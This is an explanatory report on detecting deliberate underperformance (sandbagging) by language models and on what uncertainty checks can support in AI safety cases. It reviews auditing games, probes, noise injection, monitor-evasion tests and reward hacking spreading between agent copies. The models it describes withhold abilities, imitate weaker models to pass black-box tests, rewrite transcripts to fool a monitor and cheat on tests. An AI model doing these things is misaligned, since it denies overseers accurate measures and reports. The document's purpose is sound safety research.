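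Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 test transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to a web summary titled *Sandbagging*. Another Claude model graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. More than half the transcripts came from a variant trained only to be helpful, because the ordinary model's refusals could lower its scores on biology tasks. A review like this can find errors that look deliberate, but a deliberate error that looked like an ordinary mistake would probably get a low grade.

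To hide an ability from evaluators and still use it elsewhere, a model has to recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) quotes these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the card gives little idea of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

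*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the blogger peralice put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested cheating rather than sandbagging, but it suggests that a current model can behave very differently when told that it is being tested.

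### Scores too low for guessing

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave language models a test that neuropsychologists use on people who may be faking a memory problem. Random guesses are sometimes right, so someone who scores well below chance must be recognizing right answers and avoiding them.

On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average. The standard deviation is

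√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.3

A guesser would score 12 or less only about once in 1,000 tests, since 12 is three standard deviations below the average for guessing. Such a low score is therefore evidence that the model knows some of the answers. A model that knew 90 of the answers and deliberately avoided them all would typically score only two or three, from lucky guesses on the other ten questions.

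Suppose the same model aims for 40. An honest model that knew 20 answers and guessed the remaining 80 would also score about 40, since a quarter of its guesses would be right. The test compares the score with the 25 expected from guessing alone, and 40 is well above that, so the overseer would conclude that the model knows a little.

Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who fake, and that clinicians get most of their detection power by combining several tests. A score below chance is strong evidence of faking, but a score above chance doesn't rule it out. Treating a below-chance score as evidence of deliberate errors also assumes that when a model can't answer a question, its guesses are unrelated to the right answer. On questions built around popular misconceptions, a model could score below chance without sandbagging because it has learned the misconceptions.

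### Favouring an answer position

In a first study, from April 2026, Cacioli told three small models to underperform on ten-option questions, where random guessing would score about 10%. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. The lowest score among the 12 combinations of model and subject was 15.6%, so none fell below chance.

Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. They could avoid right answers when Cacioli told them more specifically to choose the least likely option, and Qwen then scored as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. They evidently did not take "underperform" to mean that they should find the right answer and avoid it.

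Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to underperform by favouring the middle of the list, choosing option E for 32% of questions and F for 26%. Its accuracy therefore depended on the position of the right answer. On physics questions whose answer was E, it scored 33 percentage points higher when told to underperform than when told to answer normally. This preference for certain positions also explains why it did not fall below chance. If right answers are spread evenly across ten positions, a model that always picks E still gets 10% of them.

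The content of the questions might have made E and F attractive, so Cacioli rotated the options in a second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama chose E 51% of the time in the original order and 50% after rotation, even though E now held different answers. The model got 4% of questions right when the correct answer was A but 72% when it was E, far more than the 38% it got overall when it was trying.

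An overseer could look for this pattern without access to the model's internals by measuring how evenly its answers are spread over the positions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even, Cacioli measured 0.97 under ordinary instructions and 0.68 when the model was told to underperform. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure compares answers to different questions.

The preference was a tendency, not a fixed rule. After rotation, Llama kept the same letter on only 37% of questions, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for position-following. The preference also varied in strength. E's share was 32% in the first study and 51% in the second, though both used the same 2,000 questions.

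When Cacioli sampled five answers per question under an instruction to underperform, the most common answer made up only 47% of them on average. A sampling check would often have classified this disagreement as ignorance. Cacioli did not repeat the sampling under ordinary instructions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the instruction to underperform.

The evidence for this signature comes from one small model following a blunt instruction. Nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure would produce the same pattern in a model that was trying its best. Cacioli expects the signature to be least useful against more sophisticated models, which could choose wrong answers based on their content.

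### The auditing game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators reported a more demanding test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team of three or four people trained the models, a blue team of similar size tried to work out which ones were sandbagging, and a referee enforced the rules.

The teams used ten model organisms, five in a trial game and five in the final one. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with a secret password than without it, which showed that it still had the ability. The red team also gave some models harmless odd habits, so that the blue team could not win by flagging everything strange.

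In the trial game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. Trying different prompts made the team moderately suspicious of the other, and it did not accuse any honest models.

In the first phase of the final game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table gives its estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging:

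| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling every model honest would have classified three correctly. Some of the team's estimates were probably exaggerated, because it needed at least 90% on every sandbagger to win, but the direction of the errors is clear. After the first phase, the blue team recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

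#### Real mistakes that looked deliberate

Much of the trouble came from honest models that looked suspicious. An automated reviewer flagged Baobab for sandbagging on a science test, partly on the grounds that its 49.9% accuracy might have been chosen to look neither weak nor strong. The reviewer also cited impossible arithmetic in Baobab's answers, but those errors were ordinary mistakes. Yew was a copy of the small model that the blue team had been given as a trustworthy comparison. Yew seemed to be a larger model, so the team expected more of it and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed.

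Prompting also misled the team. The team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but honest models improved too, sometimes with unrelated prompts. Different models also responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than two of the honest models.

Asking the models directly whether they were sandbagging would have helped little. Cooney and colleagues asked 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which the red team built Cedar and Oak, and it falsely confessed in three of its answers. A smaller Llama model did so in six.

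#### Borrowed doubt

Black-box tests, which use only a model's outputs, failed when the sandbagging model imitated a genuinely weaker one. For example, when Cedar was asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8, while the weaker model answered 6. Both mistakes look natural. When given its password, Cedar correctly answered 11.

The same problem should affect uncertainty checks, although the game did not test them. A weaker model's uncertainty is real, and it tends to be highest on the questions the model is least able to answer. A good enough imitation would show the same uncertainty on the same questions. Its repeated answers would disagree about as often as the weaker model's, and its confidence could be just as well calibrated. An overseer who looked for suspicious patterns, such as low confidence on easy questions and high confidence on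 hard ones, would find none and would conclude that the model was honest but limited in ability.

### What the probes detected

A model can imitate a weaker model's outputs without having its activations, so probes had a better chance of detecting sandbagging. The blue team trained its deception probes in much the same way as the Apollo probe. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. The scores were lower when the researchers later gave Cedar its password, even after adjusting for whether its answers were right. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, since the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

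The probes failed on Oak, whose scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password. They also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, two habits that Oak shared with the honest Baobab. The red team had expected this. Maple's scores looked high, but only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger, more varied set.

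The blue team's one useful test of its probes was to tell each model to sandbag and check whether the probe's score rose as performance fell. The score on Oak did not rise, so the team ignored that probe. The probes on Cedar were right, but the team gave them little weight because it couldn't be sure what they had learned to detect.

After the game, the researchers trained probes specifically on sandbagging, using a small model they had told to underperform. These probes did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a later study in which probe performance varied by model and carried over poorly between types of deception. This fits the low score of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes on a model trained to underperform in mathematics.

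The rules gave the probes an advantage because the red team could train models against black-box tests but not against probes. Cedar's high scores therefore came from a model that nobody had trained to evade the probes.

### Recovering an ability by training

The blue team's most successful method was to fine-tune each model on a single worked solution by a stronger model, then measure how much its score rose. The reasoning is that one example can't teach a model much science or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there.

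Cedar improved on the tests where it was sandbagging, roughly in proportion to how much it was holding back, which convinced the blue team. The team ran out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, but when the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so an improvement from training can greatly overstate how much a model was hiding.

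Honest models also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, so the blue team still suspected it, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% on tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. The blue team also used whichever stage of training gave the best score, which tends to make any model's improvement look larger.

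These false positives matter much less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. An honest model that improves after one example was also performing below its ability, and the evaluator now has a better estimate of that ability. The researchers therefore recommend training on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether the model was sandbagging.

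To recover performance, the training has to match the task. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its score on hacking challenges. Training Cedar on a science question did raise its hacking score, by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged across many subjects. Training models not to refuse harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, did not recover performance.

The method trains a model on correct demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research, where overseers most need the method. A model might also perform well whenever it suspects it is being trained, then sandbag elsewhere. The researchers raised this possibility but did not test it.

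### Disturbing the model instead of watching it

Tice and colleagues tried to expose sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should make an honest model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt the deliberate underperformance before it destroys the ability, so the score may rise before it falls. The overseer doesn't need the worked solutions that training would require, or a signal of doubt from the model.

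They ran each test at many noise levels with five sets of random noise, then calculated

φ = m/b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. If a model gets 40 questions right without noise and 60 at the best noise level, φ is 1.5. An honest model can also end up slightly above 1, since m is the best of many attempts.

For honest models, φ was between 1.00 and 1.14. For models told to underperform, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. For two models trained to hide an ability behind a password, it was 3.1 and 5.0. The highest values are partly due to very low starting scores, because a model that starts with half the questions right can at most double its score. In the scenario with the developer's note, two noisy versions of Mistral Large solved all 30 problems, and their reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

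The method did much worse on the auditing game's models. When the researchers tried it after the game, φ averaged 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but 1.09 is within the range that Tice and colleagues found for honest models. Noise also improved some scores when the models had their passwords, so an improvement alone did not show that a model was sandbagging.

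Tice and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken on harder tests, where noise could destroy the model's ability as quickly as it removed the underperformance. The auditing game included difficult science, programming and hacking tasks. Training may also have made underperformance more ingrained in Cedar and Oak than in a model that was only following a prompt.

### Trained habits and real reasons

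In some ways, Cedar and Oak were probably harder to catch than a model that chose to sandbag today. Their training had already determined when and how they would underperform, so they didn't need to work it out in writing. A model with its own reasons might have to decide which tests to fail, by how much, and which mistakes would look natural. Mistral Large wrote down its reasons. Another model in the trial game, trained from instructions to underperform, sometimes made obviously intentional errors. The researchers think that today's models probably could not reliably sandbag without being detected unless they had special training, though they give no strong assurance of this.

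In other ways, the organisms may have been too easy a test. Training on one example may stop a model from answering badly when the password is missing, but a model that underperforms to protect a goal might resist that training or adapt to it. Neither Cedar nor Oak had anything to gain from the blue team's mistakes. Both came from the same base model and faced one blue team on tests with clear right answers, so we can't infer a general detection rate from the game.

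Probes might work better or worse on a model with a real motive to underperform than on Cedar. Cedar may have been imitating a weaker model by reflex, with little representation of itself as underperforming, and a model that understood what it was doing might give a probe more to detect. But a model with a real motive might not represent its behaviour as deception either.

The failures are easier to generalize than the successes. Cedar shows that a model can withhold an ability and pass for an honest weaker model in black-box tests, whatever caused it to do so. The success of training on one example depends much more on the cause, because it shows only that this kind of trained underperformance is easy to undo.

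## What uncertainty checks can support in a safety case

A developer who wants to use a model's answers without reviewing each one needs an argument that this is safe. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence. Engineers in several British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI, where the developer has to show that the probability of a system causing a catastrophe in a particular setting is below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%.

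### Claims, arguments and evidence

The developer starts with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An uncertainty check would usually support the claim that answers which pass it are safe to use without review. In the moderation example, that part of the safety case might look like this:

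| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Verdicts that pass the check can stand without human review |
| Evidence | On a labelled test set, the check flagged 80% of wrong verdicts |
| Argument | Wrong verdicts in use will resemble those in the test set, so the check will flag about 80% of them too |

The safety argument can fail even if the evidence is accurate, because the model may make deliberate errors in use that are missing from a test set of honest errors.

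Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four types. In their example, a robber won't steal a diamond because he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security company vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). A developer could try to use an uncertainty check in a control argument, since the check restricts which answers people use without review. But a control argument has to assume that the model follows its best available strategy for causing harm, so the check's success at catching honest errors is the wrong evidence for it.

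A trustworthiness argument could use an uncertainty check as evidence that the model is truthful. Clymer and colleagues define truthfulness as requiring that the model's answers be calibrated and that its errors not be systematically subversive or dangerous. Calibration tests support only the first requirement.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider models that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

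P(harm) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

Suppose a developer estimates these factors at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives a risk of 1%. Suppose also that the harm would come from one false answer that nobody reviews. The developer then adds a check that catches 80% of honest errors. The last factor assumes the model is scheming, so the developer should reduce it only by the share of deliberate errors the check catches. If that share is 10%, the risk falls to 0.9%. Using the 80% figure instead would wrongly give 0.2%. Balesni and colleagues warn that any such probabilities would currently be poorly calibrated, and they use the formula mainly to organize the reasoning.

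Feigned doubt could also weaken a safety case, because Balesni and colleagues' main arguments all depend on evidence that the model did not sandbag in tests of its abilities. An overseer who mistook feigned doubt in those tests for real doubt would count it as evidence of safety.

### A check that removes most errors

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, 90 are honest errors and 10 are deliberate errors. A check flags 10% of the right answers, 80% of the honest errors and 10% of the deliberate ones.

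| | All answers | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Honest errors | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| Deliberate errors | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 163 | 837 |

The error rate is 10% before the check and 3.2% among the answers that pass, but the share of errors that are deliberate rises from a tenth to a third.

Passing the check is no evidence that an answer is free of deliberate error. The check flags 16% of all answers but only 10% of deliberate errors, so deliberate errors are slightly more common among answers that pass (1.08%) than among all answers (1%).

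The improvement also looks smaller if deliberate errors do more damage than honest ones, as they might if the model chooses them for their effect. Suppose an honest error does 1 unit of damage, a deliberate error does 20, and reviewers correct every error they see. The number of errors falls by 73%, from 100 to 27, but total damage falls by only 32%, from 290 units to 198.

A more accurate model would make the imbalance worse. If it made only 10 honest errors and the same 10 deliberate ones, the check would pass two of the honest errors and nine of the deliberate ones.

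These rates are invented, and nobody knows how often current models make deliberate errors in ordinary use. But on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. An overseer who used a model to sort or grade material would be exposed to this kind of error.

### What published risk reports rely on

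No published safety case or risk report from 2025 or 2026 seems to rest on an uncertainty check, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one developer, Anthropic. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and listed its main kinds of public evidence: capability tests, tests for specific threats, an alignment audit, a trial with model organisms, the behaviour of deployed models, similarity to earlier models, and safeguards.

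Later reports follow much the same pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic named internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits as its protections. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, assesses how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed. It excludes risks from "honest mistakes", the errors that uncertainty checks catch best.

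That report also describes a test of Anthropic's training monitor on known reward hacks, which are ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of them. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the model grading it accepted it.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety case that relies on the model's written reasoning instead of its uncertainty.

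The need for strong evidence is growing. In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from Mythos Preview very low. By August, it had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026).

### Combining checks

An obvious response to an imperfect check is to add more. If three checks each miss 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only

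0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Engineers often use redundancy in this way. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a car with independent brakes on each wheel, which can still stop if one brake fails.

Uncertainty checks are not independent of one another, because a model that consistently and confidently gives the same false answer can pass a sampling check, a consistency check and a check of its stated confidence.

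The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses) × P(third misses | first two miss)

Suppose 10% of errors are settled falsehoods that every check misses. Each check independently misses 11% of the other errors, so its overall miss rate is still 20%. Once the first check has missed an error, the second misses it 56% of the time. If both have missed it, the third misses it 91% of the time. All three miss 10.1% of errors, about 13 times the 0.8% found by multiplying their individual miss rates.

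Adding checks also creates more work. If each check independently flags 10% of right answers, the three together flag 27% of them.

Clymer and colleagues suggest training AI monitors on different data so that they make different mistakes, then testing whether they do. A developer can test uncertainty checks in a similar way by counting how many known errors get past all of them. But if those errors are all honest mistakes, the count doesn't measure how many deliberate errors would get past every check. A check that brings in outside information, such as a comparison with known facts, is likely to add more than another measure of the same model's uncertainty.

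### Copies of a model as witnesses

Vaid (2026) shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agreement between copies of a model can be mistaken for independent confirmation when the copies see each other's work.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy a specific test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, where an automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

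An overseer who treated five such copies as independent would calculate the chance of all five cheating as 0.07⁵, or about one in 600,000. If instead one copy cheats, the system accepts its code, and each of the other four cheats with a probability of 94% after seeing it, the chance is

0.07 × 0.94⁴ = 0.055

or about one in 18. This is only an illustration, since the two rates come from different experiments.

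Cheating also spread without labels in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. In another experiment, a copy of the same model reviewed the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated themselves. The reviewer's result is encouraging because it shows that a copy can judge the work well when its role is to review it. The other agents were a poor source of confirmation because they were doing the same task and had seen how a teammate cheated.

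Other results suggest keeping copies of a model in separate conversations. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. Separate conversations remove this influence, but copies can still independently favour the same false answer.

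The effect depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid studied forbidden shortcuts in code rather than lies told to an overseer, so the evidence about deliberate errors is indirect.

The labels matter for anyone who stores checked answers where other agents can read them. Agents copied a cheat much more often when the record listed it as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. By the same reasoning, an overseer should not mark an answer as approved just because the model showed no doubt about it.

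### Weak and strong hopes

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be one useful tool among many. A moderate signal is enough for this, even if the detector responds to something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that a detector will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal, so that a safety case could rest on the detector.

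The difference is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is lying about a hidden goal. A detector flags 1% of honest answers and misses a fraction m of lies. If the model passes, the chance that it is lying becomes

0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8 × 0.99)

To lower an overseer's suspicion from 20% to below 5%, the detector must catch about 80% of lies. If the overseer starts at 50%, the detector must catch about 95%. The Apollo probe caught about 5% of lies from models trained to lie, which would lower the overseer's suspicion only from 20% to 19%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach for current methods and that the weak hope is still plausible.

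Cooney and colleagues also sketch the argument that the strong hope would need. Its main claim might be that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. The evidence would be the detector's miss rate in contests where one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them. The argument must then show that the miss rate would be no higher in real use. They identify three gaps in the argument.

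The first problem is proving that the test models believe the opposite of what they say. This matters less for an uncertainty check used only to find wrong answers, because the overseer can label an answer wrong without knowing what the model believes. But the overseer does need to know what the model believes to measure separately how well the check catches deliberate errors.

Another gap is that a model might recognize the test and behave differently in it. It could show doubt about its false answers during the test, which would make the check look effective, and then show none in real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this for lie detectors.

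Finally, the contest must put the detector under at least as much pressure as the developer's own training does. A small team with limited computing power may miss kinds of lying that a much larger training run could produce by accident. Uncertainty checks have the same problem, since months of training could remove signs of doubt that remain in a lightly trained test model.

Uncertainty checks meet the weak hope for honest errors, and sometimes for deliberate ones, for example when models report low belief in their own deceptive answers. To meet the strong hope, an overseer would have to infer from a model's lack of doubt that it is not deceiving anyone. A model that has settled on a lie has no doubt to detect, so a lack of doubt is weaker evidence against deception than a lie detector's result.

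### What would give a check more weight

Developers should test the check on models that give wrong answers on purpose. If it flags all of 100 independent deliberate errors, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of errors of that kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, they would need about 300 errors and no misses. The main limitation is that these results apply only to the kind of error tested, so the test models should deceive in several ways. At least one should imitate a weaker model, because that tactic was enough to defeat the black-box tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

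The check is also stronger evidence if nobody has trained the model on its signal, since rewarding a model for agreement among its answers can teach it to give the same wrong answer every time. Anthropic describes a similar policy of treating its outer layer of monitoring like a held-out test set, which developers use to measure a model but not to train it. When monitoring reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate test that recreates it, then trains on data that differ from both the monitoring data and the test.

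Such a policy is hard to follow perfectly. A technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic doesn't know how much this affected the model. A safety case that relied on an uncertainty check would need similar records showing whether the signal had ever influenced a reward.

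Feedback can weaken a check even without training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks to make them harder for the training monitor to detect. With a single attempt, none scored below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try repeatedly, about 40% did. Overseers therefore have good reason not to show a model its scores.

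#### Random review

Some human review should not depend on the check at all. The simplest method is to review a random sample of the answers that pass. If an overseer reviews each of them with a probability of 2%, and 100 are deliberate errors, the chance of reviewing at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

The model can't lower an answer's chance of being reviewed by appearing confident, because the overseer doesn't use the model's confidence to select answers. The model must also be unable to predict which answers the overseer will review.

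The method needs many answers. In the 1,000-answer example, only nine deliberate errors pass, and the chance of reviewing at least one is 17%. Raising that chance to 87% would take about 11,000 answers, enough for 100 such errors to pass, and about 190 random reviews.

Reviewers must also notice the errors in the work they review. If they notice only half of the deliberate errors they review, the 87% falls to 63%. Even when they notice an error, they may not know whether it was deliberate.

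Random review is better at revealing a pattern than at preventing a particular error. Of the 100 deliberate errors, the overseer would review only two on average. That may be enough if each error does only a little damage and the developer withdraws the model after finding one, but not if a single error could be catastrophic.

Clymer and colleagues give a formula for the case where a developer stops using a system as soon as it catches a harmful attempt. If each attempt is independent, the chance that one succeeds before the developer catches any is

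P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

If each deliberate error has a 2% chance of being caught and a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, a disaster happens before any error is caught about 5% of the time. If the chance of disaster is also 2%, this happens half the time. Clymer and colleagues add that attempts may not be independent, because a system could learn from those that nobody caught.

### Why an imperfect check is still worth having

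Honest errors are probably far more common than deliberate ones, and they also harm people, for example when a doctor acts on a wrong answer. In the 1,000-answer example, reviewers find 73 errors in the 163 flagged answers. They would find about 16 in 163 answers chosen at random.

Random review would find more deliberate errors than the uncertainty check. The 163 answers flagged by the check include one deliberate error, while 163 random answers would include 1.6 on average. But the check finds so many more honest errors that reviewing the same number of answers at random would be better only if a deliberate error did more than about 90 times as much damage as an honest one.

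That could be true of an AI agent with access to critical systems, but probably not of a model that answers trivia questions. In most settings, the overseer can review all the answers the check flags and some of those that pass. Reviewing 2% of the passing answers would add about 17 reviews to the original 163.
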